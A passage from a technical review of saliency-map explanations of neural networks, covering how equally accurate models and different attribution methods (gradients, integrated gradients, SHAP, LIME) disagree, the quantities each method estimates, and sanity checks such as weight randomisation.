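- Three tabular datasets, containing features of spoken letters, 8 × 8 handwritten digits and artificial waveforms, with a network of two hidden layers.
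- Two image datasets, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with a 20-layer ResNet.

They kept the networks in each pool whose test accuracy was within a set tolerance (0.1 to 3 percentage points) of the best. They computed maps with input gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion (which covers parts of the input) and layer-wise relevance propagation (which passes the output score backwards through the layers). For every pair of networks that predicted the same class for an input, they measured the fraction of top-scoring features that the two maps shared.

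On tabular data, varying the starting weights generally gave the lowest overlap between maps, while varying the data order or dropout gave more similar maps. Pools in which everything varied gave much the same results as pools in which only the starting weights varied. On images, the differences between these sources of variation were much smaller, which is compatible with the modest effect of fixing the starting weights in the experiment by Woerl and colleagues.

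The size of the Rashomon set was a poor guide to how much its networks disagreed. On tabular data, varying the starting weights often gave the smallest set, because accuracy varied more and fewer networks came close to the best. Yet the networks in these sets disagreed most, both in their maps and in their predictions. The measure of disagreement in predictions was the share of test cases on which at least two networks in the set differed. The smaller sets had higher values even though adding networks to a set can only increase this share. On images, increasing the tolerance admitted many more networks but hardly changed the overlap of their maps.

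This makes sense because the size of a set doesn't measure how much its members differ. A hundred near-copies of one network form a large set with almost no disagreement. The sets also contain only networks that ordinary training reached, so other good networks with very different maps could exist.

The overlap measure used by Apicella and colleagues doesn't subtract the overlap expected by chance, so an overlap of 30 per cent means much more for the top 5 per cent of features than for the top 25 per cent. This problem is more important than the one they raise, which is that the measure may behave differently on images. They argue that accidental agreement is more likely there because the top 10 per cent of a CIFAR-10 map contains about 307 values, compared with a handful in a tabular dataset. But two random selections of 10 per cent share about 10 per cent of their members on average, whatever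 the number of features. With more features, the overlap just varies less around that average.

Their other, more serious caveat is that the experiment used one architecture for all the tabular datasets and another for all the image datasets, so it can't show whether the type of data or the type of network explains the difference in results.

### Driving scenes

In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect in models that predict what a car will do next. The inputs were descriptions of how objects in a scene relate to one another, such as "close" or "very far", rather than pixels. The models were 100 collections of decision trees and 32 graph neural networks, which process all the objects in a scene together. The 32 networks were selected from 116 because they performed within 5 per cent of the best one.

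Spieker and colleagues used SHAP to rank about 40 features of the object that human annotators had marked as relevant. They measured agreement between models with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all models give the same ranking. W averaged 0.32 for the trees and 0.07 for the networks. The average rank correlation between two models was therefore about 0.31 for the trees and 0.04 for the networks, so the networks' rankings were almost unrelated to each other.

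For correct predictions, W rose to 0.40 for the trees and 0.14 for the networks. The networks' increase may be partly an artefact. Two unrelated rankings have an average W of 0.5, and a single ranking always has a W of 1. If the calculation included only the networks that predicted a scene correctly, scenes with very few such networks would raise the average.

Spieker and colleagues are reassured that the models agreed better on the few most influential features, with a kappa statistic of 0.6 to 0.9. However, the version of kappa they describe assumes that chance would label half of the features important. If two unrelated networks each picked one of 45 features at random, they would agree that nearly all the others were unimportant, and their kappa would be about 0.91. A kappa of 0.6 to 0.9 is therefore little evidence that the models agreed.

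The study doesn't establish why the networks disagree. A driver might stop for a pedestrian or for a ball rolling into the road, so different models could rely on different but equally good reasons. The networks may also have more capacity than the data can constrain. Many of the features also describe the same pair of objects in different ways, so a model can replace one with another, much as a regression can replace one pixel with its neighbour.

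### Changing the type of model

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 tabular datasets, then used SHAP to rank the features for cases in which all five models predicted the same class. The rank correlation between two models' rankings was below 0.5 in 35.4 per cent of the comparisons. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression.

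The paper concludes that the type of model largely determines the explanation, but its results for neural networks don't fit this well. In a further comparison, the average correlation between explanations was 0.83 for two linear models and 0.72 for two tree-based models, but only 0.55 for two neural networks, barely above the 0.51 to 0.53 for models of different types. Retraining a neural network changed its explanation almost as much as replacing it with another type of model. The paper acknowledges that its account does not cover this.

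A control experiment is also weaker than it looks, because it probably compared each model with itself. The paper reports a correlation of exactly 1.000 between the explanations of models trained with different random seeds using XGBoost, a popular tree-based method, and presents this as proof that training randomness plays no role. But XGBoost's default settings use all the rows and columns at every step, so changing the seed probably had no effect.

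The paper also offers a theorem, according to which the gap between trees and linear models persists with unlimited data if the true function contains interactions, and disappears if it contains none. Two steps need checking:

- The proof treats models that predict the same class as if they had the same score. The scores x₁ and x₁(1 + x₂²) always have the same sign and so give the same class, but only the second depends on x₂.
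- The theorem overlooks curved functions without interactions. Suppose the true score is x₁² + 10x₂ + 0.1x₃, where x₁ and x₃ are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and x₂ is −1 or 1. A linear model can predict every class correctly while giving x₁ no weight. When x₁ = 1 and x₃ is positive, it ranks x₁ below x₃, whereas a tree model that fits the score well ranks x₁ above x₃.

The measured gap between trees and linear models is large and doesn't depend on the theorem. But it comes from tabular data, so it can't show how much two image classifiers with different architectures would disagree.

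### Does more training data help?

Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023), in *Can we Agree?*, trained models on datasets of increasing size, starting from 16 samples, and compared their SHAP explanations. The explanations varied greatly with fewer than 128 samples and generally became more similar as the datasets grew.

Poiret and colleagues used five small tabular datasets and conventional models such as logistic regression and decision trees, so their study is indirect evidence about saliency maps. When they refitted the same type of model to different parts of the data, the rank correlation between sample size and agreement was 0.89 for one dataset but 0.46 and 0.41 for two others. Neither of these lower correlations remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

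They also report that different types of model converged on a consensus, but they defined the consensus as the average explanation of these same models at the largest sample size. Some convergence was therefore inevitable. They observed that models trained on very small samples sometimes agreed closely while predicting badly, so close agreement does not guarantee accurate predictions.

For neural networks there is a theoretical result. Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, studied how much replacing one training image can affect a gradient map. Under smoothness assumptions about the loss, with step sizes that shrink during training, their upper bound is proportional to

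Tᵃ / (n − 1),

where n is the number of training images, T is the number of training steps and a is a number between 0 and 1. With a fixed number of steps, ten times as many images make the bound about ten times smaller. In practice larger datasets usually get more training steps. If T grows in proportion to n, the bound shrinks only like 1/n¹⁻ᵃ, which may be very slow.

The result doesn't imply that two networks trained on a large dataset will have similar maps. Ye and Farnia average over the random choices made in training before comparing the two datasets, so variation from the starting weights cancels out. The bound could be tiny even if every new set of starting weights gave a different map.

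### Smoother and coarser maps

Ye and Farnia also trained networks on two separate parts of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and compared their maps of the same test image. SmoothGrad made the two networks' maps more alike but less like each network's own gradient. In their theory, adding more noise likewise lowers the bound on instability and raises the bound on the difference from the original map. They recommend the original gradient for debugging a particular network and more smoothing for studying the phenomenon behind the data.

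Smoothing didn't always help. Woerl and colleagues found that SmoothGrad had almost the same signal-to-noise ratio on Imagenette as the integrated gradients it started from (0.68 against 0.70). The two studies smoothed different maps and measured stability differently, so they don't directly contradict each other.

Another option is to score regions instead of pixels. *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks* (2024) computes gradients for super-pixels, groups of neighbouring pixels that look alike. Two networks trained on separate parts of ImageNet had considerably more similar maps this way. As with clustering in regression, the gain comes from making a less specific claim. The similarity measure may also exaggerate the gain, because both maps follow the same super-pixel boundaries and so share many edges even if they highlight different regions.

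*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations for Attribution* (2025) correlates the region scores of different models. These correlations stayed stable when the models were retrained from new random seeds. Such a summary can be reproducible even when the individual maps are not.

Some methods change the training instead. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) combines adversarial training with smoothing inside the network and obtains sparser maps that change less when someone adds noise to the image. This makes a single network's map more stable, but two networks trained this way could still have very stable maps that differ from each other.

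### Averaging over networks

Woerl and colleagues recommend training many networks and averaging their maps. If the networks are independent draws from the same training procedure, averaging n maps divides the noise at each pixel by √n, so averaging 30 multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by about 5.5. For the input gradient on Imagenette, the ratio would rise from 0.59 to about 3.2, and the similarity between two independent 30-map averages would be about 0.91, compared with 0.26 for two single maps. A ratio of 10 would take almost 300 networks.

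The average map estimates μ, the expected map over all the random choices that the analyst varies. For some methods, it is also exactly the map of an ensemble that averages the networks' logits. This is true of gradient maps, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. It is also true of integrated gradients, and of SHAP if every network uses the same reference values. It isn't generally true of Grad-CAM, which discards negative values.

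This may help to explain why Poiret and colleagues found that, for four of five datasets, the average of several models' explanations was similar to the explanation of an ensemble of those models. They took absolute values before averaging, so positive and negative contributions that would cancel in the ensemble's score still added up in the average explanation.

Averaging can't remove an error that all the networks share. Let t be the map the analyst really wants, such as the true effect of each pixel on a disease. The expected squared error of an average over n networks is

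‖μ − t‖² + ‖σ‖²/n.

Adding more networks shrinks only the second term. The first depends on what the networks have in common, including the architecture, the optimiser and the training data.

Suppose an analyst fits the three-pixel regression many times by gradient descent, each time from random starting coefficients with an average of zero. Each run ends at (⅓, ⅔, ⅓) plus a random multiple of (1, −1, 1), because training leaves the null-space part of the starting point unchanged. The average over many runs approaches (⅓, ⅔, ⅓), the ridge answer. If the true coefficients are (1, 0, 1), this answer has a squared error of 4/3, which more runs would not remove. If the starting coefficients were instead scattered around (1, 0, 0), the average would approach (⅔, ⅓, ⅔). Averaging thus replaces an arbitrary dependence on one starting point with a dependence on the distribution of starting points,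 which acts like a penalty.

For the same reason, networks that start from the same pretrained weights may produce explanations that agree but are wrong. Poiret and colleagues suggest that a shared start could align explanations, but it might do so by reducing σ while leaving the distance between μ and t unchanged or even increasing it.

An average map can also hide differences between the networks. If half of the networks recognise a dog by its ears and half by its tail, the average map highlights both at half strength, although no network uses both. Woerl and colleagues think something like this happens, because part of the variation they saw came from networks concentrating on different features of the same class. Apicella and colleagues therefore advise reporting the spread with any average, either as a standard deviation or as the share of networks in which a feature ranks near the top.

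### Fixing the form of the explanation before training

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, try to reduce the arbitrariness during training. They work at the company Guide Labs and describe Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They note that equally accurate models can have contradictory attributions, and respond by fixing three parts of the explanation for every training run:

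- *A library of concepts.* The model represents text partly through about 33,000 named concepts, which an automated system labelled in the training data.
- *A sum over concepts.* The logit for each possible next word is exactly the sum of one contribution per concept, plus a remainder.
- *A meaning for "absent".* The attribution of an input word is the drop in the logit when a mask symbol replaces that word. The model sees masked text throughout training, so such inputs are familiar to it.

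The mask could make attributions to input words much better determined, because training teaches the model to predict missing words from the words that remain. If two models learn the correct probabilities with and without a certain word, they must agree on how much removing that word changes the log-probability of the output. Their logits could still differ, for the reason given in the previous section, so attributing the log-probability would be safer.

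A fixed list of concepts doesn't determine how much each one contributes. If "tennis" and "sport" are always present together, contributions of 2 and 0, 0 and 2, or 1 and 1 give the same logit. This is the same null space problem that occurs with pixels.

An image model with a fixed set of explanatory parts shows that the problem is real. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, study classifiers that compare parts of an image with learned examples, or prototypes, and add up the weighted similarities. They keep the network and the prototypes fixed and look for all the final-layer weights w that fit nearly as well as the best weights w*. Near w*, the loss is approximately

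L(w*) + ½(w − w*)ᵀH(w − w*),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. The weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum therefore form an ellipsoid, which is longest in the directions that matter least to the loss. Within it, the weight of prototype j can take any value in the range

w*ⱼ ± √(2ε(H⁻¹)ⱼⱼ).

If this range includes zero, a good model can do without that prototype. In one example, removing a prototype roughly doubled the weight of another, fairly different one. Donnelly and colleagues removed up to 100 prototypes from models for birds, cars and dogs, and test accuracy held up. They see this as an advantage, because a doctor who distrusts a prototype can choose an equally accurate model without it. A prototype's weight in one model is therefore weak evidence that the class can't be recognised without it.

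A fixed form does make explanations from different training runs directly comparable, since they refer to the same concepts and the same kind of removal. One would have to train such a model several times to find out whether the explanations agree.

### Different maps can each be right

In these experiments, equally accurate networks have different saliency maps, but each map may still describe its own network correctly. Woerl and colleagues write that the variability "does not imply that attribution results are wrong", only that they must sometimes be incomplete.

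*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* compares XGBoost and logistic regression on 200 people for whom they predicted the same income category. XGBoost relied mainly on marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression relied mainly on education, sex and age. Someone auditing the logistic regression for its use of sex needs that model's own explanation, because the XGBoost explanation would wrongly reassure them and an average of the two would understate the model's reliance on sex. For this audit, a method that gave both models the same explanation would be worse than one that showed the difference.

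For someone studying what determines income, the disagreement is a reason for doubt. If the question has one correct ranking of the features, at most one of two different rankings can match it, and the models' accuracy may not show which. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) proposes treating disagreement among equally good models as a warning that an explanation may not reflect the process behind the data, and agreement as a sign that it does. The warning is sound, but agreement is weaker evidence, as the regression simulations showed, and weaker still among networks with the same architecture and training procedure.

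## Comparisons of attribution methods on one fixed model

Two attribution methods can give different maps for the same network and image because they calculate different quantities. The difference isn't due to non-identifiability, since the analyst has the model and can run it on any input and calculate all of the maps.

### What the methods return for a linear model

For the linear model f(x) = β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ + b, each common attribution method reduces to a short formula. The derivative with respect to pixel j is βⱼ everywhere, so integrated gradients from a baseline image x′ give that pixel a score of βⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ).

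SHAP gives the same score because switching pixel j from its reference value to its actual value changes the output by this amount, in whatever order SHAP switches the pixels.

| Method | Score of pixel j |
|---|---|
| Input gradient, or its average over noisy copies of the image | βⱼ |
| Gradient times input | βⱼxⱼ |
| Integrated gradients, SHAP, occlusion or unpenalised LIME, with reference image x′ | βⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) |
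| SHAP, replacing absent pixels by values from a set of images | βⱼ(xⱼ − average value of pixel j) |

Take the three-pixel model with β = (⅓, ⅔, ⅓) and the image (1, 2, 1), for which its output is 2.

- The input gradient is (⅓, ⅔, ⅓).
- Gradient times input is (⅓, 4/3, ⅓), which adds up to 2.
- Integrated gradients from the training image (1, 1, 0) are (0, ⅔, ⅓). The first pixel gets zero because it has the same value in both images. The scores add up to 1, the difference between the two outputs.
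- SHAP against the average training image (½, 1, ½) gives (1/6, ⅔, 1/6), which also adds up to 1.

The choice of baseline can reverse the sign of a pixel's score. A pixel with value 0.4 and coefficient 1 scores 0.4 against a black baseline of 0, but −0.6 against a white baseline of 1.

### Both sources of disagreement in one table

The model above is one of four that fit the two training images perfectly. The table shows all four models' maps for the image (1, 2, 1). For the last column, suppose that every image is a(1, 1, 0) + b(0, 1, 1), where independent coin tosses set a and b to 0 or 1. The average image is still (½, 1, ½).

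| Input gradient (coefficient image) | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients from (1, 1, 0) | SHAP, absent pixels replaced by averages | SHAP, absent pixels estimated from those present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (¼, ½, ¼) |
| (⅓, ⅔, ⅓) | (⅓, 4/3, ⅓) | (0, ⅔, ⅓) | (1/6, ⅔, 1/6) | (¼, ½, ¼) |
| (½, ½, ½) | (½, 1, ½) | (0, ½, ½) | (¼, ½, ¼) | (¼, ½, ¼) |
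| (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (½, 0, ½) | (¼, ½, ¼) |

The maps differ along a row because of the method and down a column because of the model. An analyst who chooses gradient times input still has four possible maps, one for each model. The middle pixel contributes the entire output in the first map and nothing in the last.

Gradient times input adds up to 2 in every row, because every model outputs 2 for this image. The three columns to its right add up to 1 in every row. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, biomedical researchers increasingly prefer methods whose scores add up in this way. The property is useful for checking a calculation, but not for choosing between models that make the same predictions.

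Only the last column is the same in every row, because it depends only on predictions for images that can occur. The drawback is that the middle pixel gets the largest score even for the model (1, 0, 1), which does not use it.

### Curved functions and interactions

The methods can differ in more ways on non-linear models. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* uses the one-pixel model f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), which rises steeply and then levels off. At x = 1 the gradient is only 0.034, because brightening the pixel further would hardly change the output. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline give 0.993, which is how much the output would fall if the pixel were set to zero.

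Its other example is the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients give each pixel ½, because neither has any effect without the other. With a baseline of (1, 0), they give the first pixel 0 and the second 1, because only the second pixel changes.

Integrated gradients and SHAP can also disagree when they share a baseline. For the model x₁²x₂ at (1, 1), with a baseline of zero, SHAP gives (½, ½) because the output is zero unless both pixels are present. Integrated gradients gives (⅔, ⅓) because the output is more sensitive to the first pixel than to the second along the path from the baseline. Both sets of scores are calculated correctly and add up to 1.

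### How often methods disagree in practice

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) gave the problem its name. The study began with interviews of 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, 21 had often run into disagreement between methods, and 24 thought that the raw scores of different methods were not comparable. The interviewees cared more about the top features, their order and their signs.

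Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures:

- *Feature agreement* is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common.
- *Rank agreement* counts a shared feature only if it has the same rank in both.
- *Sign agreement* counts it only if it has the same sign in both.
- *Signed rank agreement* requires the same rank and the same sign.
- *Rank correlation* compares the order of a chosen set of features.
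- *Pairwise rank agreement* is the share of pairs of features that both explanations put in the same order.

These measures can differ greatly for the same two explanations. Suppose one method ranks seven features A to G, and another moves A to the bottom but keeps the rest in order. For the top five, feature agreement is 0.8 and rank agreement is zero. Across all seven, rank correlation is 0.25 and pairwise agreement is 0.71.

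The study compared LIME, KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP that needs only the model's outputs), the input gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. It used two tabular datasets, one on criminal defendants (COMPAS) and one on loan applicants, as well as news articles and photographs.

For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants. Sampling error is an unlikely cause, because KernelSHAP covered all 128 combinations of the seven features, and Krishna and colleagues increased the other methods' sample sizes until the explanations stopped changing.

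The input gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients. Agreement was much weaker between the two pairs, only the second of which multiplies by the input. This pattern fits the formulas for linear models.

Feature agreement was higher than most of the other measures, but two random rankings of seven features would have an average feature agreement of 0.71 at k = 5.

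The methods disagreed at least as much on the neural network as on logistic regression. Krishna and colleagues suggest that each method may have more difficulty finding the true explanation of a complex model. A simpler reason is that the methods calculate different quantities, which differ more when a model has curves and interactions, so the explanations would disagree more even if they were calculated perfectly.

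On news articles, rank agreement for the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions, but only 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

The regions came from segmentation maps, which usually divide a photograph into a background and a few objects, so the methods had little room to disagree. The pixel result may largely reflect multiplication by the input. Even in a linear model, βⱼ and βⱼxⱼ have a rank correlation of about zero if the pixel values are centred on zero and unrelated to the coefficients, and the ranking keeps the signs.

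### What practitioners do about it

Krishna and colleagues then showed 25 people, about half of them from industry, pairs of conflicting explanations of the COMPAS network. They had picked pairs that disagreed strongly, so the study doesn't measure how often people face such a choice. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7 per cent of the times it was offered and gradient times input 7.0 per cent.

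They gave three main reasons:

- One method was better in general, because of its theory, its stability or how recent it was (33 per cent).
- One explanation matched their intuition better (32 per cent).
- LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23 per cent).

Some of these reasons do concern what a method measures. One participant distrusted the gradient because it might hold only "very locally", a good objection if the user wants to know about large changes. Choosing by intuition is riskier, because an explanation that looks wrong may be correctly showing a flaw in the model.

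Fourteen participants said they had encountered disagreements between explanations in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to resolve the disagreements, and two suggested measuring how faithful each explanation was to the model.

*XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison easier by displaying two versions of SHAP, LIME and rules extracted from the model side by side for one random forest. Three specialists found the display useful for avoiding too much trust in a prediction. Users resolve contradictions between the explanations with their knowledge of the subject. That knowledge can show that a model behaves implausibly, but not which explanation describes the model correctly.

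*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) gives developers a way to control, during training, how much a model's explanations disagree. This produces a different model whose explanations agree better, but it doesn't settle which explanation of the original model was right. Agreement that has been trained into a model is also poor evidence that the explanations are right where they agree.

### Newer measurements on image networks

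The algebra of attribution methods can explain both their agreement and their disagreement. In *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation*, Rahman, Shuva and colleagues (2026) predicted children's cognitive scores from regional and connectivity measurements from brain scans. In their best models, the correlations between integrated gradients and gradient times input were at least 0.96. The correlation between the raw gradient and integrated gradients was as low as −0.35.

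The high figure is expected from the formulas, since integrated gradients started from zero here. The two methods are then identical for a linear model, and also for a ReLU network without biases, because its gradient is constant along the line from zero to the input. Rahman and colleagues rightly treat the agreement as consistency between two related calculations, not as evidence that either map is biologically valid.

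*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) marks where two saliency maps agree and disagree on each blood-smear image that a network checks for malaria. A user can then see whether the maps disagree about the parasite or the background, which a single correlation would not show. Two architectures gave similar Grad-CAM maps, with the bright area near the centre of the image, where the parasite was. However, a method that highlighted the centre of every image would have looked just as good.

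*Feature salience* (2026) found a more troubling agreement when it altered the brightness of images and added watermarks. With a few exceptions, the attribution methods gave similar results, but their scores mostly followed how conspicuous a feature was. Lightening raised the importance scores and darkening lowered them. Whether the watermark was a misleading clue to the class during training explained at most 3 per cent of the variation in its importance. When the experimenters inverted the colour encoding, most methods gave watermarked areas lower scores instead of higher ones.

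The factor xⱼ − x′ⱼ partly explains this. With a black baseline, it is largest for bright pixels, so every method that includes it tends to favour them, whatever the network has learned. Agreement among several such methods is therefore weak evidence that a bright region matters to the class.

The best method may also depend on the network. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a test on medical images in which the region-based method XRAI was the most repeatable on one architecture but performed differently on another. The paper argues that researchers should attribute stability to the model and method together.

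### When disagreement is informative

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a strict rule. A disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the two methods share a baseline, a path, a way of perturbing the input and a definition of what it means for a feature to be absent. Otherwise the disagreement reflects those choices. It recommends four steps:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output, such as the same class's logit, and score the same units, such as pixels.
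2. Compare their baselines and their definitions of an absent feature.
3. Estimate each method's numerical error by running it again with more samples or steps.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the first three checks reveal no difference.

These steps would prevent many false alarms, but the rule is too strict. If two methods share all these choices, any difference between them is often due to little besides numerical error, rather than to the model.

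Comparing two attribution methods can reveal something about the model if their formulas show what a difference in scores means. For example, integrated gradients and SHAP with the same baseline give identical scores when the model is a sum of functions of single pixels. If their scores differ by more than the numerical error, as happens for the model x₁²x₂, this proves that the model contains an interaction.

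### Regions where explanations agree

For methods that remove features and observe the effect, *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) traces disagreement to two sources: how a method treats interactions, and whether it accounts for correlations between features. The paper proves that if two methods remove features in the same way, their scores differ only by interaction terms. If the methods treat interactions in the same way, their scores differ only because of the distributions they use to fill in absent features.

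Their example is the model

f = 3x₁x₂ + x₃ + 2x₄.

Here x₁ is normally distributed with mean zero, and x₂ and x₃ are each 1 or −1 with equal probability. x₄ has mean x₃, so these two features are correlated.

On its own, x₁ has an average effect of zero, because x₂ is as likely to be −1 as 1. Adding x₁ when all the other features are present has an effect of 3x₁x₂. SHAP splits the interaction equally between x₁ and x₂, so it gives x₁ half of this. GRANITE divides the data into cases with x₂ = 1 and cases with x₂ = −1. Within the first group, the effect of x₁ is 3x₁, and all three methods agree.

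Correlation works differently. For a case with x₃ = x₄ = 1, the effect of x₄ by itself is 2 if the method ignores the correlation and about 2.76 if it includes the information x₄ gives about x₃. Splitting the data by x₃ removes this disagreement, but both values become zero because x₄ in this case equals its average of 1 in the group with x₃ = 1.

The methods agree after the split partly because they now compare each case with its group instead of the whole population. That may be a sensible comparison, but it doesn't show that either original result was wrong.

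A few regions can be enough for a table with few features. In an image, thousands of pixels depend on one another, and fixing a few of them would leave most of the dependencies in place. The framework also doesn't cover the input gradient, which removes no features.

### Logical relations with known answers

On real data, nobody knows which inputs a correct map should highlight. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, therefore used artificial datasets whose classes follow logical rules made from AND and OR. With every combination of inputs available, they could work out which sets of inputs are enough to determine the class. They also included inputs that the rule does not use and required that a map never rank such an input above one that the rule needs.

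Every method analysed failed in at least some situations. Many gave irrelevant inputs scores above zero, or scores that varied strongly from case to case, so no fixed score, such as zero, could identify an irrelevant input.

A small calculation shows why one score per input can be ambiguous. Write AND as x₁x₂ and OR as x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂. When both inputs are 1, SHAP and integrated gradients with a zero baseline give (½, ½) for both rules. Yet AND needs both inputs, while OR needs only one. A score for the pair,

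f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0),

distinguishes them, because it is 1 for AND and −1 for OR. Schwenke and Atzmueller likewise found practical advantages in scoring pairs of inputs.

Some saliency maps counted as failures may still describe the network correctly. Suppose a network classifies OR perfectly by checking whether its output, x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃, exceeds ½. The third input never changes the class, but when all three inputs are 1, the gradient is (0, 0, 0.1). A gradient map therefore ranks the irrelevant input first, although it gives the slope of the output correctly.

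As in the suppressor tests, such failures count against reading the scores as a general ranking of relevance, not necessarily against the methods.

### Which quantity each method estimates

The estimand is the quantity that would answer the user's question if one could calculate it exactly. Joshi and colleagues recommend stating the estimand before choosing a method, then checking whether the available evidence determines it. They write about the internal workings of language models, but their advice also applies to saliency maps.

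| Method | Estimand for one pixel | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Rate at which the output changes with the pixel | The model |
| Integrated gradients | The pixel's share of the change in output on a straight path from the baseline | The model and the baseline |
| SHAP, replacing absent pixels | Average change in output when the pixel takes its actual value | The model and the reference images |
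| SHAP, estimating absent pixels | Average change in expected output when one learns the pixel's value | The model and the joint distribution of the pixels |
| LIME | Coefficient in the best linear fit to the outputs for partly hidden images | The model, the hiding procedure, and the weights and penalty in the fit |
| Activation pattern | Slope when regressing the pixel on the prediction | The predictions and the population of images |

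Grad-CAM is harder to classify because it enlarges a map from a chosen layer, and its value at a pixel does not necessarily measure the effect of changing that pixel.

Joshi and colleagues distinguish between associations, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about a particular case. They warn that evidence for one does not automatically support claims about the next. The activation pattern measures associations, as does the version of SHAP that estimates absent pixels. The input gradient describes the effects of changing pixels, as does the version of SHAP that replaces pixels.

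If the network is deterministic, an analyst can also easily check a counterfactual about its output by changing the pixel in the same image and running the network again. This shows what the network would have done. Editing a scan doesn't change the patient, however, so the check can't show what would have happened if the patient's brain had been different.

Joshi and colleagues also define an equivalence class as all the hypotheses that the available interactions cannot distinguish. The four linear models above belong to one such class if an analyst sees only predictions for images that can occur. That analyst can identify only the last column of the models' table, while an analyst with access to one particular model can identify every column for that model.

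Many apparent conflicts therefore arise because a method estimates something other than what the user wants to know. A user who wants to know whether brightening a pixel would raise the output can calculate the gradient or try the change. The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues shows that integrated gradients and SHAP can't be relied on for this.

### Disagreement after the estimand is fixed

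Two analysts who agree on the estimand may still get different maps from the same model, for example because of numerical error. Software approximates the average gradient along a path by averaging over a limited number of points. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1), with a zero baseline and K equally spaced points ending at the image, each pixel gets (K + 1)/(2K) instead of the correct value of ½. The score is 1 with one point, which is the same as gradient times input, 0.55 with ten points, and 0.505 with a hundred. Analysts can use the adding-up property to detect this error. With ten points, the scores total 1.1 when the output is 1, so the calculation needs more points.

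SHAP has random error when it samples the orders in which pixels appear, but more computing time reduces this error. In the same example, a pixel gets credit 1 if it comes second and 0 if it comes first. The average over 100 random orders has a standard deviation of 0.05, and quadrupling the number of orders halves that deviation.

More computing time can't remove disagreement about the distribution of the images. To estimate absent pixels from those present, an analyst has to learn how the pixels depend on one another. With 754 scans of 4,096 pixels, predicting one absent pixel from thousands of others is a regression with more inputs than samples, so the analyst again needs a penalty or some other assumption. Two analysts who choose different penalties may get different SHAP maps of the same scan, even if they use the same network and agree on what the map should measure.

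## Tests of whether a map follows the model

An analyst can check whether a saliency map describes the network it is meant to explain, even when the data don't determine how pixels relate to the outcome in the world. Nobody knows in advance which pixels a large network uses, so researchers test the map indirectly. They alter the network or the image and see whether the map and the output respond as they would if the map were accurate.

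### Replacing the learned weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests:

- *Parameter randomisation.* Compute the map for a trained network, replace its weights with random values, and compute the map again for the same image. Adebayo and colleagues did this in a cascade from the output layer down, and also one layer at a time. If the map hardly changes, it can't depend much on what the network learned.
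- *Label randomisation.* Train a second network on the same images with shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95 per cent of them. If its maps resemble the first network's, they don't reflect the relation between images and labels.

They ran the first test on Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier, and both tests on small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

The input gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially, but the Guided Backprop maps did not, even when every weight in the network was random. Guided Backprop is a variant of the input gradient that sets negative values to zero at each ReLU unit during the backward pass. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backprop map by the Grad-CAM map, also failed the test. Both methods produce crisp outlines much like those of an edge detector, a filter that needs no network, so someone choosing a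 method by eye could easily favour them. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), a later rerun of the test, also found that maps from methods that leave the gradient unmodified change when the weights are randomised.

For gradient times input and integrated gradients, the result depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. The outline of a bird stayed visible after they randomised several blocks of the network, and the absolute values of the maps remained correlated. But the rank correlation between the signed values fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

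The input image alone can make the gradient-times-input maps of two unrelated networks look similar. Suppose a fifth of the pixels are white (1) and the rest black (0), and the two networks have unrelated, normally distributed gradients. Both maps are zero at every black pixel, so the correlation between their absolute values is about 0.58, although the correlation between their signed values is about zero.

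Woerl and colleagues found that retraining alone changes gradient maps a great deal. In a label randomisation test, a large change in the map after shuffling the labels is therefore informative only if it exceeds the difference between the maps of two networks trained on the correct labels.

### Why the outcome depends on the task

A picture of a digit contains one object on an empty background. An untrained network also responds mostly to the digit, so a good method might highlight the digit for both networks. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore built tasks in which the correct maps for trained and untrained networks should differ:

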